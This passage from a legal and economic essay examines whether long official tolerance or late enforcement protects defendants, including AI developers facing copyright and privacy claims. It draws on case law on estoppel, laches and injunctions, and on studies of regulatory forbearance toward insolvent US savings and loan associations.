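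Federal prosecutors still charged some sellers. In Montana in 2012, a judge acknowledged that officials' statements had been enough to convince people they could safely enter the medical marijuana business. But he rejected a defence based on the policy, even though some defendants faced mandatory sentences of at least five years.

Price thinks such decisions are harsh but mostly right. He weighs fair notice to the individual against the separation of powers, the principle that Congress makes the law and the executive carries it out. A promise of non-enforcement that bound later governments would amount to changing the law. English kings once claimed the power to suspend statutes, and the US Constitution denies that power to presidents by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully. In 1806 a man on trial for preparing a private military expedition offered evidence that the government had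 known of it and approved. Justice William Paterson ruled the evidence irrelevant because a president cannot authorise what the law forbids.

Price argues that the more the courts protect people who relied on one president's leniency, the more they entrench that leniency and the less freedom the next president has to enforce the law. He therefore concludes that the law must usually remain enforceable, even against someone who has been treated unfairly.

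Courts are more sympathetic when officials have told someone that an act is legal, and the Supreme Court has sometimes overturned convictions on that ground. Officials often have authority to interpret a law, although they cannot cancel it. The defendant must still have had good reason to believe them, which means that a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice without asking further questions.

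Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, would protect more people. She argues that when one authority legalises conduct that another still treats as a crime, people should have a defence if the officials in charge of the criminal law openly accept the legalisation. Without that defence, she says, those officials would be luring people into punishment. Price replies that federal officials also tolerated southern states' violations of civil rights law, and that nobody should have been able to rely on that tolerance.

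He also rejects a compromise under which a government could never punish what people did while a lenient policy was in force. Under that rule, a president could suspend a gun law or a pollution law for four years by announcing that he would not enforce it.

### Where reliance should win

Price makes several exceptions, mostly where protecting people would burden Congress little. One concerns information people had given the government. Under the DACA programme, immigrants who had arrived as children gave the government their addresses in return for a temporary promise not to deport them. He thinks a new administration may end the programme but should not use the applications to find the applicants. It could still build its cases by other means.

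Another exception covers people one step removed from the main offence, such as a landlord who rents a shop to a marijuana seller. The government can still prosecute the seller, so excusing the landlord does not cancel the law.

Reliance on nonenforcement also deserves more protection when Congress itself stops enforcement. Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical marijuana laws, and a federal appeals court has let defendants invoke that ban. Courts that protect these defendants take no power from Congress, because Congress chose to be lenient.

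Price's last exception is a narrow version of desuetude. Suppose officials openly announce that they will not enforce a law, and keep that policy unchanged for fifteen years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. The government should then have to show that it has continued to enforce the law in comparable cases. If it cannot, it should not punish people for what they did under the policy. The defence would apply only to acts that are wrong only because the law prohibits them, and the government could still announce a change and enforce the law from then on.

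Requiring an open policy of non-enforcement partly answers the objection that officials could repeal a law by neglecting it. Opponents can attack an announced policy in Congress and sometimes in court, and a policy that survives several presidents, preferably from both parties, probably has public support. The requirement also excludes neglect that officials would be ashamed to admit, such as the failure to enforce civil rights law under segregation.

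Marijuana sellers did not get fifteen years of tolerance. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the guidance in January 2018, little more than eight years after the first memorandum. One change of government can therefore end the tolerance before the defence becomes available, so the defence would mainly help people whom politics had already protected for a long time.

Price also distinguishes between people who understand legal risk and people who do not. A bank or a large commercial landlord has lawyers and should know that leniency may end. A small landowner or the owner of a single marijuana shop can more plausibly claim confusion. Price would prefer presidents to issue pardons and Congress to amend outdated laws, because everyone could safely rely on those.

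### Copyright owners who look the other way

Copyright enforcement depends mostly on private owners, so leniency usually comes from them. Tim Wu's article *Tolerated Use* (2008) deals with infringement that owners know about, or could easily discover, but do nothing to stop. Fan websites are one example. An owner may find a lawsuit too expensive, want to keep the goodwill of fans, or think that the copying helps to sell the original. The owner's tolerance doesn't make the copying legal, and the owner can later decide to sue. Wu suggested that owners publish "no action" policies listing the uses they would leave alone.

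Such a promise would not raise Price's main objection, because an author who gives up her own claim is not repealing copyright law for everyone else. By his reasoning, a private owner's promise should be a firmer basis for reliance than a president's. But it would bind only the owner who made it, so a developer that copied books by 100,000 authors would need a promise from each of them.

Tolerating one use does not imply consent to another. For years many website owners let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers. A developer cannot infer from this that the same owners would accept a chatbot that answers readers' questions without sending them to the owners' sites.

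### Do these tests protect AI developers?

Neely's test concerns criminal statutes. Wilful copyright infringement for profit can be a crime in the United States, but the cases against AI developers are mostly civil claims by the people whose work they copied. Johnson, citing Calabresi, notes that civil laws seldom fall into disuse, because someone usually finds it worthwhile to sue. The nearly 200 suits against AI companies would keep copyright law in use even if prosecutors stopped enforcing it.

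Suppose a court applied the test anyway. Training on copyrighted text, if it is wrong at all, is probably wrong only because the law prohibits it, although a judge may think differently about a developer that knowingly took books from a pirate site. The copying is certainly pervasive, but developers have rarely been open about exactly which works they used. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, compared with about half a century between the last prosecution under West Virginia's statute and Printz's offer. The defence would also be awkward to plead, because a developer would be arguing both that its long and open violation had cancelled the law and that training is fair use and violates nothing.

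The condition requiring an official policy of nonenforcement is clearly not met, since the Federal Trade Commission and data protection authorities have applied existing law to AI. Neely quoted the German jurist Savigny, who held that contrary acts interrupt a custom. Lawsuits filed within a year of a product's release are such acts. The paper trail that helped Printz would not help a developer, since open copying suggests an innocent belief only when nobody is objecting.

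The test comes closer to fitting what ordinary users do. Johnson mentions a New York City rule against recording public performances, which tourists with smartphones break hundreds of times a day without consequence. Someone who asks an image generator to draw a famous cartoon character for a child's birthday card is in much the same position.

Developers fare no better under Price's criteria. The Justice Department's 2026 filing in the OpenAI case, which argues that training can be fair use, comes closest to an official assurance. It concerns what the law means, so it resembles the kind of advice that courts protect. But developers trained the disputed models before the filing, so they could not have relied on it. It might help a developer facing a federal prosecution for later copying, but it does not bind the judge or The New York Times. A fifteen-year period would begin only with an open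 policy of leniency, and even if it had begun with ChatGPT's release, it would run until November 2037.

Developers, who have lawyers, resemble the banks in Price's distinction. A small company that built its product on someone else's model is more like the landlord in the marijuana example. Price's reasoning would support sparing that company a penalty for its past use, while the developer would still have to defend its conduct.

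The position is different when legislators grant the delay. A European employer that uses high-risk hiring software in 2026 does not need a reliance defence against the relevant AI Act duties, because the legislature postponed them.

Even a successful defence might not keep a model on the market. Suppose a privacy regulator openly tolerated scraping from 2027 to 2042, and a company trained a model on scraped data in 2040. Under Price's proposal, a new regulator in 2043 could not fine the company for the scraping. But if the law also forbids using unlawfully collected data, each new sale of the model could count as present conduct, which the proposal does not protect. The regulator could then order the company to withdraw the model.

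## How courts treat enforcement that comes late

Defendants often accept that the law is in force but argue that officials or a rights holder waited too long to apply it to them. Few argue that the law has lost its force. Judges can dismiss the case, let it proceed without fining the defendant, or award money but refuse to stop the practice. They can also rule that an agency never had the power it now claims.

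One hypothesis is that delay seldom cancels liability but often weakens the remedy, and that it also weakens an agency's claim to powers it has never used. Judgments are a good but imperfect test of this. Most of the leading cases come from the US Supreme Court, which mainly takes hard cases. Courts also never see the cases that regulators dropped because they thought they had waited too long, so judgments probably understate the harm delay does.

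### Wrong advice from the government

A company whose regulator merely stayed silent has a weaker excuse than someone whom officials wrongly advised. Cases on wrong advice therefore show roughly the most that such a company could hope for. In those cases, people pleaded estoppel, asking the court to hold the government to what its officials had said.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) concerned a nonprofit organisation that cared for patients at home. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid for much of its work, and a federal job-training programme paid some of its staff. The organisation asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare payments, whether it could claim those salaries from Medicare as well, and a manager told it more than once that it could. The organisation used the extra money to expand from about 4,000 home visits in 1974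 to more than 81,000 over the next three years. The advice was wrong, and in 1977 Travelers recalculated the accounts and found it had overpaid $71,480.

The Supreme Court let the government reclaim the money. The organisation had lost only what it should never have received, and it had relied on oral advice from an intermediary that it knew could not settle questions of policy. Its growth did not help its case, as Justice Stevens compared it to a business that expands on an interest-free loan of public money and could hardly claim a right to stay at its new size.

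The claim fell to about $63,800 after a review board found that Travelers had missed a three-year deadline for giving written notice about the 1975 payments. The fixed time limit protected the organisation from part of the debt, although its reliance on official advice had not.

Charles Richmond had a more sympathetic case in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). He was a former Navy welder who drew a disability pension and drove a school bus. Before taking on overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. An official told him he would lose his pension only if he earned too much two years in a row, and gave him a government form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond lost six months of pension, worth $3,993, and the Supreme Court refused to restore it because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out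 only what Congress has authorised.

The justices noted in that case that "we have reversed every finding of estoppel that we have reviewed", but they declined to say that estoppel could never work against the government. The Department of Justice's now-archived *Civil Resource Manual* gives the general rule that officials may enforce public laws even where this causes hardship. The reasoning resembles Price's objection to binding promises of non-enforcement, since an official whose mistakes bound the government could in effect change a statute by misreading it. The justices also worried that agencies would stop giving free advice if every error could cost them money.

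An AI developer who says that regulators knew about scraping and did nothing has less to rely on than Richmond, who had a government form.

### Fair warning before punishment

Judges protect people much more when the government wants to punish them than when it wants its money back. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. An Ohio statute had removed that right, and the state prosecuted the witnesses for contempt. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police chief of Baton Rouge let civil rights demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, and the state then convicted their leader of demonstrating near it. The Supreme Court overturned convictions in both cases.

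These officials had spoken directly to the defendants shortly before the events. *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973) extended the principle to a regulator's long-standing practice. An 1899 law forbade anyone to discharge "refuse" into navigable rivers without a permit. Until December 1970 the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, consistently applied it only to waste that got in the way of ships. In August 1970 the company released iron, aluminium and other industrial waste into the Monongahela River. The judge refused to hear evidence that the Corps had misled the company, a jury convicted it on four counts, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $2,500 on each.

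The Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered the waste and that the government could prosecute even though the Corps had never set up a formal permit system. But it held that the company should have been allowed to prove that it had relied on the Corps's regulations, because the prosecution could not go ahead if the company had received no fair warning. The government objected that nobody could still have trusted the Corps, since the Court had read the law broadly in 1966, four years before the discharges. The justices left the trial court to decide whether the company had relied on the regulations and whether that was reasonable.

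Seventy-one years after Congress passed the law, the company had a possible defence for its four past discharges but no right to discharge again.

Courts separated past from future conduct even more clearly in two rulings on indecent broadcasting. Since the late 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American television, had generally left isolated swear words alone. In 2004 it adopted a stricter policy and applied it to earlier programmes. According to *Unanimous Supreme Court Invalidates FCC's "Fleeting Expletives" Indecency Decisions* (2012), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these included live awards shows with swearing that Fox broadcast in 2002 and 2003, and an episode of ABC's *NYPD Blue* that showed an actress's buttocks for seven seconds. The FCC fined ABC's stations about $1.24 million.

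In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's change of policy, ruling that it was not arbitrary, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. When the dispute returned in 2012, the justices ruled 8–0 against the FCC because, according to SCOTUSblog's summary, it had not given the broadcasters fair notice before the programmes aired. The FCC lost its penalties for the old broadcasts, but the Court did not stop it from having a stricter policy for new ones.

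*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) comes closest to a case in which an agency's inaction cancelled liability. Drug companies had employed sales representatives to visit doctors since at least the 1950s, and had not paid them overtime because the law exempts "outside salesmen". The Department of Labor never took action against the industry, but in 2009 it began telling courts that the representatives were entitled to overtime. The Supreme Court refused to defer to this new reading, saying that it would expose companies to very large bills for conduct that officials had tolerated for decades. The Court thought it more plausible that the department had considered the practice lawful than that it had failed to notice a whole industry breaking the law.

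The Court then interpreted the exemption for itself and ruled, five to four, that it covered the representatives. Strictly speaking, the companies won because they had not broken the law. But the law was unclear, and decades of official silence supported their reading of it. Delay could help a defendant most on liability in cases like this, and the legal status of disputed uses of AI is often unclear in the same way. However, the inference from silence depends on an established practice that officials could hardly have missed. It is weak for conduct that companies hid or that officials publicly questioned from the start.

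Time limits also protect defendants who cannot show that anyone misled them. A general federal statute gives agencies five years to seek civil fines, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that the period starts with the violation, even if the agency discovers it later. Where that statute applies, an agency that sued in 2026 over data a company scraped in 2020 could not collect a fine for the scraping. It might still be able to order the company to change its current practices.

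### Eight decades of leaving tobacco alone

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried for the first time to regulate ordinary cigarettes. It had found that 82% of adult smokers first smoked before they were 18. Its rules would have banned sales to minors, made shops check the identification of buyers under 27, and restricted advertising. The FDA received more than 700,000 public comments on the proposed rules, more than on any other subject in its history.

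By then the FDA and its predecessor had for 82 years denied that they had this power. In 1914 the Bureau of Chemistry announced that it could regulate tobacco only if the seller claimed that it treated disease. The Surgeon General told Congress the same thing in 1964, as did FDA commissioners in 1972 and 1988. When a campaign group petitioned the FDA in 1977 to regulate cigarettes as drugs, the agency refused, and then defended its refusal in court.

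Congress meanwhile wrote its own tobacco rules. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and disease, the Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette makers to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer". Congress had the order postponed, then passed a 1965 statute that replaced it with a label saying only that smoking might be hazardous to health. The statute also barred agencies from requiring any other health warning on the packet. Congress passed five more tobacco statutes by 1992 and rejected several bills that would have given the FDA authority. In 1976, after a judge ruled that the consumer safety agency could regulate cigarettes, Congress removed that power.

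Tobacco companies sued over the 1996 rules and won by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). Justice O'Connor's argument ran as follows:

1. The FDA must keep a drug or medical device off the market unless it can be reasonably sure that it is safe.
2. The FDA itself had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.
3. If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
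4. Congress had passed six statutes on the assumption that companies would go on selling cigarettes.
5. So Congress could not have meant the law to cover them.

The FDA argued that it did not have to ban cigarettes because a ban would be more dangerous than leaving them on sale. Millions of smokers were addicted, the health system might not cope with their withdrawal, and a black market could sell them something worse. The Supreme Court rejected this argument from entrenchment. The statute required the product to be safe, and the harm that a ban might cause did not make cigarettes any safer. The agency had acted so late that it could not credibly ban cigarettes, and the majority believed that the statute allowed nothing milder.

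In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, the majority ruled against the FDA because Congress had built a separate system for tobacco while the agency kept assuring it that the drug laws did not apply. The majority accepted that an agency may change its mind, and it did not treat the bills Congress had rejected as decisive. An agency that had stayed silent would have been in a stronger position.

It's not clear that the FDA would have done better by acting early. In 1964 the health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, warned Congress that bringing cigarettes under the drug laws might outlaw them, which Americans would not accept after Prohibition. If the FDA had claimed the power then, it might have lost it sooner, as the consumer safety agency did. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, thirteen years after the agency first tried to claim it, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug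 Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The agency later extended that authority to e-cigarettes.

An agency could repeat this mistake if it told legislators that its existing powers do not cover AI and they then passed narrower laws on that understanding. For this reason, Khan's statement that existing law contains "no AI exemption" had some legal value even while there were few cases.

### New powers and changes of policy

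The Supreme Court later applied its suspicion of late claims to power more widely. For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued permits under the Clean Air Act without counting greenhouse gases. From 2010 it wanted to require permits from factories and power stations solely because of their greenhouse gases. Read literally, the statute would have increased the number of sites needing one type of permit from fewer than 15,000 to about six million, so the EPA raised the statutory threshold to cover only the largest. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court ruled that the agency could not rewrite the threshold, and that judges should be sceptical when an agency discovers a sweeping new power in an old statute. The Court called this approach the "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

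But in 2014 the Court did let the EPA limit greenhouse gases from sites that already needed a permit for other pollutants. Those sites produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from fixed sources, and the EPA had hoped to cover 86%. An agency that adds a new concern to a power it already uses is in a much safer legal position than one that claims authority over new businesses. That favours data protection authorities and consumer agencies that apply familiar duties to AI companies over an agency that tries to license AI models under a statute that never mentions them.

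Agencies that do have the power must also explain why they are changing course. In 1978 the Department of Labor accepted that car dealers did not have to pay overtime to service advisers, the staff who discuss repairs with customers. It reversed this position in 2011. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) the Supreme Court gave the new rule no weight because the department had barely explained the change, even though dealers and their staff had negotiated pay under the old policy for decades. Two years later the Court decided for itself that the exemption applied.

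*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) involved only five years of leniency. The department had announced the end of the DACA immigration programme in 2017, when about 700,000 people depended on it. All parties agreed that the department could end the programme. The Supreme Court blocked the decision by five votes to four because the acting secretary had considered neither how people had relied on DACA nor whether to keep the protection from deportation while withdrawing benefits such as work permits. The government pointed out that the original memorandum had disclaimed any legal rights. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this might reduce the weight of people's reliance but did not entitle the department to ignore it.

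The DACA recipients got more than the marijuana sellers in Montana, but the sellers had asked a judge to excuse a crime. The recipients asked only that officials reconsider, which a court can order without cancelling any law. The practical effect was still large, since the administration left office in January 2021 without ending the programme.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made delay riskier for agencies in another way. Fishing companies objected to a 2020 rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, under a 1976 statute that did not clearly authorize the charge. The Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept it since. An agency that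 first explains how a law applies to AI twenty years after the law was enacted cannot expect that advantage.

This does not always favour companies, because judges need not defer to an agency's older, more lenient reading of a law either. The Army Corps had read the 1899 law narrowly for as long as the company had known it, but the Supreme Court adopted the broad reading.

### Rights holders who sue late

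Private owners face different rules because Congress has set a time limit for their claims, which under US copyright law is three years from when a claim arises. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the court considered whether laches, the defence of unreasonable and harmful delay, could shorten this limit.

Frank Petrella wrote a screenplay that the film *Raging Bull* (1980) allegedly drew on. He died in 1981, and his daughter Paula renewed the copyright in 1991. Her lawyer wrote to the studio, MGM, in 1998, but she did not sue until January 2009. She admitted that she had waited because the film was in debt. By the time she sued, MGM had spent millions on new editions, and important witnesses had died or lost their memory. Two lower courts dismissed the case for laches, an unreasonable delay that harms the defendant.

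The Supreme Court reinstated Petrella's lawsuit by six votes to three. It held that every new copy or sale is a separate infringement with its own three-year period, so she could sue over anything MGM had done since January 2006. Judges could not set a shorter limit than the one Congress had chosen. That limit already penalised her for waiting, since MGM kept all its earlier profits, including about fifteen years' worth from after she renewed the copyright. Justice Ginsburg also saw nothing wrong with waiting to find out whether an infringement does any harm. She cited Wu's article on tolerated use and its example of fan sites, and warned that a rule of "sue soon, or forever hold your peace" would fill the courts with trivial cases.

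Justice Breyer, dissenting, replied that the three-year limit sometimes costs a late claimant nothing. He imagined a work that earns no money for 20 years and then makes a profit of 10 a year for the next 30. An owner who first sues at the end of year 23, and again every three years, can claim the whole 300. She has risked nothing, while the defendant has paid for 20 unprofitable years. The majority answered that a defendant can deduct its expenses and keep the share of profit that comes from its own work. Breyer doubted that this was enough, because after so long the defendant may already have recovered most of its costs.

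An AI company that loses money for years before becoming profitable fits Breyer's example well. The three-year limit would do little to protect it, though it could argue that most of its profit came from its engineers and computers rather than from any one author's book.

Claims can reach back even further if the owner did not know about the copying. In *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), Sherman Nealy said that his former business partner had licensed their 1980s recordings to Warner Chappell without his knowledge while he was in prison. Nealy learned of this in 2016 and sued in 2018 over uses going back to 2008. Eleven federal appeals courts start the three-year period for suing when an owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it. The Supreme Court ruled that an owner who sues in time under that rule can recover damages for the whole period of infringement.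 It did not decide whether the rule itself is correct, though three dissenting justices thought it almost certainly was not.

The date the limitation period starts matters for AI training because developers seldom publish lists of the books they copied. Suppose a company copied a novel in 2021, the author first had reason to suspect it when a dataset leaked in 2025, and she sued in December 2026. If the period started with the copying, she is too late to claim for that copy, unless a pending class action has paused the period for her. If it started in 2025, she is in time and can claim for everything. Either way, a new copy made to train a later model would start a new period. Whether each sale of the old model also does so depends partly on whether the model itself contains a copy of her book, a point in dispute between Google and the publishers.

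Estoppel works differently between private parties. An owner who deliberately misleads an infringer about whether she will sue can lose her claim completely, even if she sues within the three-year limit. The infringer has to prove that she misled it, and her silence is not normally enough.

### Money instead of an order to stop

Delay has a clearer effect on injunctions, the orders that make a defendant stop. *Petrella* barred judges from using laches to throw out a claim for damages, but allowed them to consider delay whenever they decide on an injunction or on how much of the infringer's profits to award.

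Ginsburg illustrated the limit with a housing case, *Chirco v. Crosswinds Communities* (2007). The owners of an architectural design knew before construction began that a developer planned to use it. They sued about two and a half years after their claim arose, when the developer had built more than 168 homes and families were living in 109 of them. The appeals court let them seek money but refused to consider demolition, because the owners could have stopped the project cheaply at the start and innocent people would have lost their homes. In *New Era Publications v. Henry Holt* (1989), a copyright owner had known since 1986 that a book was coming but asked for a court order only in 1988, after the publisher had printed and shipped it, and it too could claim only damages.

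Even a patent owner who sues promptly no longer gets an injunction automatically. A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on a method of selling goods online. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's general rule that courts should grant an injunction once infringement is found. The owner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge refused an injunction.

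Although the test does not mention delay, a defendant that has had five more years to grow has more customers who would suffer from an injunction, which affects both the balance of hardship and the public interest. An owner who waited will also find it harder to explain why the harm is irreparable. However, the federal appeals court for patents said in 1986 that a company that chooses to build its business on an infringing product cannot complain if an injunction destroys it.

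A model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data, looks more like demolishing the housing estate in *Chirco* than stopping sales of *Raging Bull*, the film in *Petrella*, because it would affect businesses and users who had no part in the copying. But the copyright owners in *Chirco* let construction go on before suing, whereas some authors sued OpenAI within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *Petrella*, the Supreme Court told the trial court to examine closely how far MGM had relied on the delay, since MGM knew of the claim early and could have asked a court to settle it. Developers that kept building after the first lawsuits would face the same scrutiny. A judge who thought deletion too harsh could let a model stay on sale in return for royalties, as the government's lawyer suggested for *Raging Bull*.

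### Legitimate expectations in the EU

European Union law protects reliance more formally than American law does. Under the principle of legitimate expectations, a court can hold an EU authority to its assurances if they were lawful, precise, unconditional and consistent, they came from an authorised source, and the person had good reason to trust them. Judges can strike down a decision that violates the principle, while American courts usually only require an agency to explain its decision.

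In rare cases, delay alone, or nearly alone, has been enough to defeat enforcement. In *RSV v Commission* (1987), the Dutch government gave a shipbuilding group money to cover extra costs on a project that the European Commission had already allowed it to support. The Commission took 26 months to decide that the new payment was unlawful and had to be repaid. The Court of Justice held that the group could by then reasonably believe that the Commission had no objection, and cancelled the decision.

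Courts usually allow enforcement even when it comes late. EU governments must notify the Commission before they pay subsidies, and in *Commission v Germany* (1990), which concerned an aluminium company, the Court of Justice ruled that a careful business can normally check whether they have done so. If they have not, the recipient must repay the subsidy, however helpful its own government was. Companies do not gain a right to break EU law because a national regulator unlawfully tolerated the breach. By that reasoning, a data protection authority that ignored a developer's breaches for ten years could not waive the rights of the people whose data the developer had taken, although it might find a heavy fine for those years harder to justify.

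The hypothesis generally holds up well. *Christopher* is the hardest liability case to reconcile with it, and *RSV* shows that a European court will occasionally let a recipient keep the money. Much of defendants' protection came from fixed time limits or officials' statements, and comparatively little came from silence alone.

| | Usual effect of delay | What makes the effect stronger |
|---|---|---|
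| Liability | Survives, except for conduct outside the time limit | An unclear law and decades of open practice that officials never questioned |
| Penalty | Often falls for past conduct, but not for conduct after a clear warning | Official statements that the conduct was lawful |
| Injunction | A judge may award money instead | An owner who knew early and watched, and third parties whom the order would hurt |
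| Agency power | Familiar powers survive, but judges distrust sweeping new ones and want changes explained | Legislators who relied on the agency's own denials that it had the power |

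## Two cases in which the cost of delay was measured

Judges weigh the effects of delay without putting a figure on them, but economists have calculated figures for two American cases. In the 1980s regulators left insolvent savings and loan associations open, and in the 1970s Congress exempted old power stations from its new clean-air standards.

### Why regulators kept insolvent thrifts open

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting for decades. Interest rates rose steeply after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve set out to bring down inflation. By May 1981 the US government was paying 16.30% to borrow for three months. Thrifts had to pay higher interest to keep deposits, while their existing mortgages still earned the old rates.

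The mortgages also lost value. A loan that pays $8 a year forever is worth $100 when the market rate is 8%, but only about $62 when the rate is 13%. Mortgages are eventually paid off, so they lost less than that, but by 1982 the losses at many thrifts were larger than the owners' capital. Thrifts still recorded the loans at their original value, so one could look solvent even when selling everything it owned would not have repaid its depositors.

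The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation guaranteed the thrifts' deposits. Officials could have closed the insolvent thrifts and had the insurer pay depositors whatever the thrifts' assets did not cover, but the insurer could not afford this. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017) reports that it had $6 billion and 34 employees in 1980, and that dealing with all its insolvent thrifts would have cost more than $25 billion.

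Regulators chose forbearance instead, hoping that interest rates would fall. Thomson (1993) lists the steps in *The Cost of Buying Time*. In November 1980 regulators cut the capital requirement for thrifts from about 5% of assets to about 4%, and in January 1982 to 3%. They let weak thrifts count promissory notes from the insurer as capital, and later appraised gains in property value. Congress meanwhile allowed thrifts to make more consumer and construction loans, and raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000.

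Officials also had personal reasons to wait. Closing a thrift meant admitting a loss. Kane and Yu (1994) argue in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC* that the lenient accounting protected the reputations and careers of the people in charge.

### Gambling with insured deposits

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 90. If officials close it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 10. If officials leave it open, the owners can put the 90 into a property venture that has a one-in-four chance of returning 130 and otherwise returns 60. The venture returns 77.5 on average, less than the 90 invested. But the owners keep 30 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so it is worth 7.5 to them on average. The insurer's expected bill rises from 10 to 30.

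If the same thrift had assets of 120, the owners would have 20 of their own at stake. The venture would then return about 173 or 80, and the owners' expected share would be about 18, so they would refuse it. Capital requirements exist partly to keep enough of the owners' money at stake that they refuse such ventures.

Thrifts grew quickly after regulators relaxed the rules. Their assets rose by 18.6% in 1983 and 19.9% in 1984, and thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled in size between 1982 and 1985. Thomson reports that by 1987, bad loans and investments, rather than high interest rates, accounted for virtually all of the industry's remaining problems.

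Healthy thrifts suffered too, because they had to match the high rates that insolvent thrifts offered to attract deposits. In 1987, solvent thrifts in Texas, where many institutions were in trouble, paid half a percentage point more for deposits than thrifts elsewhere.

### What the waiting cost

Interest rates fell after 1982, but most of the weak thrifts did not recover. The GAO, Congress's auditor, tracked 222 thrifts that were insolvent in December 1982. By September 1986, only 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent, and the other 77 had merged, closed or needed the insurer's help to stay open.

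Waiting can save money even when many thrifts fail, because those that recover cost the insurer nothing. Suppose regulators leave ten thrifts open, each of which would have cost the insurer 10 to close at once. Five recover, and the other five fail at a cost of 18 each, or 90 in total. Closing all ten at once would have cost 100, so delay saved 10. A study of only the five failures would compare the 90 with the 50 it would have cost to close those five at once, and would wrongly conclude that delay cost 40. Economists call this error selection bias.

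In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (1992), DeGennaro and Thomson avoided this problem by choosing their sample from the start of the period rather than the end. Of 4,038 insured thrifts, 996 missed the capital standard on 31 December 1979. They removed 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992. To estimate what acting in 1980 would have cost, they revalued each thrift's loans and deposits at market interest rates and added the cost of closing it.

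Acting at once in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992 officials had closed 361 of the thrifts directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson discounted each payment to its 1980 value, which brought the total to $20.3 billion, more than twice the cost of prompt action on the whole sample. Even on the assumptions least favourable to prompt action, acting in 1980 would have cost $14.7 billion.

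The figure for delay also excludes any cost for 171 thrifts that merged into others that later failed, and for weak thrifts that were still open. When the two economists extended the study to August 1994, they estimated the extra direct cost at more than $16 billion in 1979 dollars.

The Congressional Budget Office published a larger estimate in a June 1991 memorandum. It covered 1,130 thrifts that officials had closed since 1980 or expected to close in 1991. These had been insolvent for an average of 38 months, according to *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the work. Closing them cost $127 billion in 1990 dollars. Closing each one when it first reported insolvency would have cost $61 billion, so delay added $66 billion. The office's director, Reischauer (1991), told Congress that prompt closure could have halved the cost.

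The sample contained only failures, so it had the bias that DeGennaro and Thomson avoided. The office tried to correct for this by considering about 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s but looked solvent in 1991. It expected 70% of them to fail eventually, and allowing for the rest reduced its estimate by only $1.5 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson also object that the office ignored the interest a government saves by paying later. Their own result is therefore the safer guide to whether delay was costly, although it covers fewer thrifts.

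### When waiting paid

Lawrence White, a former regulator, claimed that by 1986 it was too late for the insurer to cut its losses by much. Kane and Yu tested this by estimating the market value of every insured thrift at the end of each year from 1985 to 1989. Between 23% and 37% of the industry was insolvent on this measure. The combined shortfall rose from $31.8 billion in 1985 to $50.7 billion in 1988.

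The study treated the shortfall as a taxpayer investment that had paid no dividends, and charged 20% a year for it. It then compared the cost of closing every insolvent thrift immediately with the cost of closing them all a year later.

| Insolvent thrifts at the end of | Effect of waiting one year | Shortfall at thrifts that became insolvent during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $9.8 billion lost | $10.4 billion |
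| 1986 | $15.7 billion saved | $4.2 billion |
| 1987 | $12.1 billion lost | $23.5 billion |
| 1988 | $29.0 billion saved | $18.1 billion |

Waiting one year therefore saved money as often as it lost money, provided that regulators then closed all the insolvent thrifts. In practice, they usually let them keep operating. Kane and Yu also doubt that delay brought a net benefit in the good years, because it probably caused some of the new insolvencies and paid for unneeded office buildings.

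Benston and Carhill (1992), in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same reports for 1985 to 1989. According to Kane and Yu, the 1992 analysis suggested that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers, chiefly because many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. This is a good reason not to assume that every insolvent owner gambles, but it is weaker evidence about the total cost, which Kane and Yu measured directly. Taxpayers lost money over the whole decade, even though interest rates had moved the way the regulators hoped.

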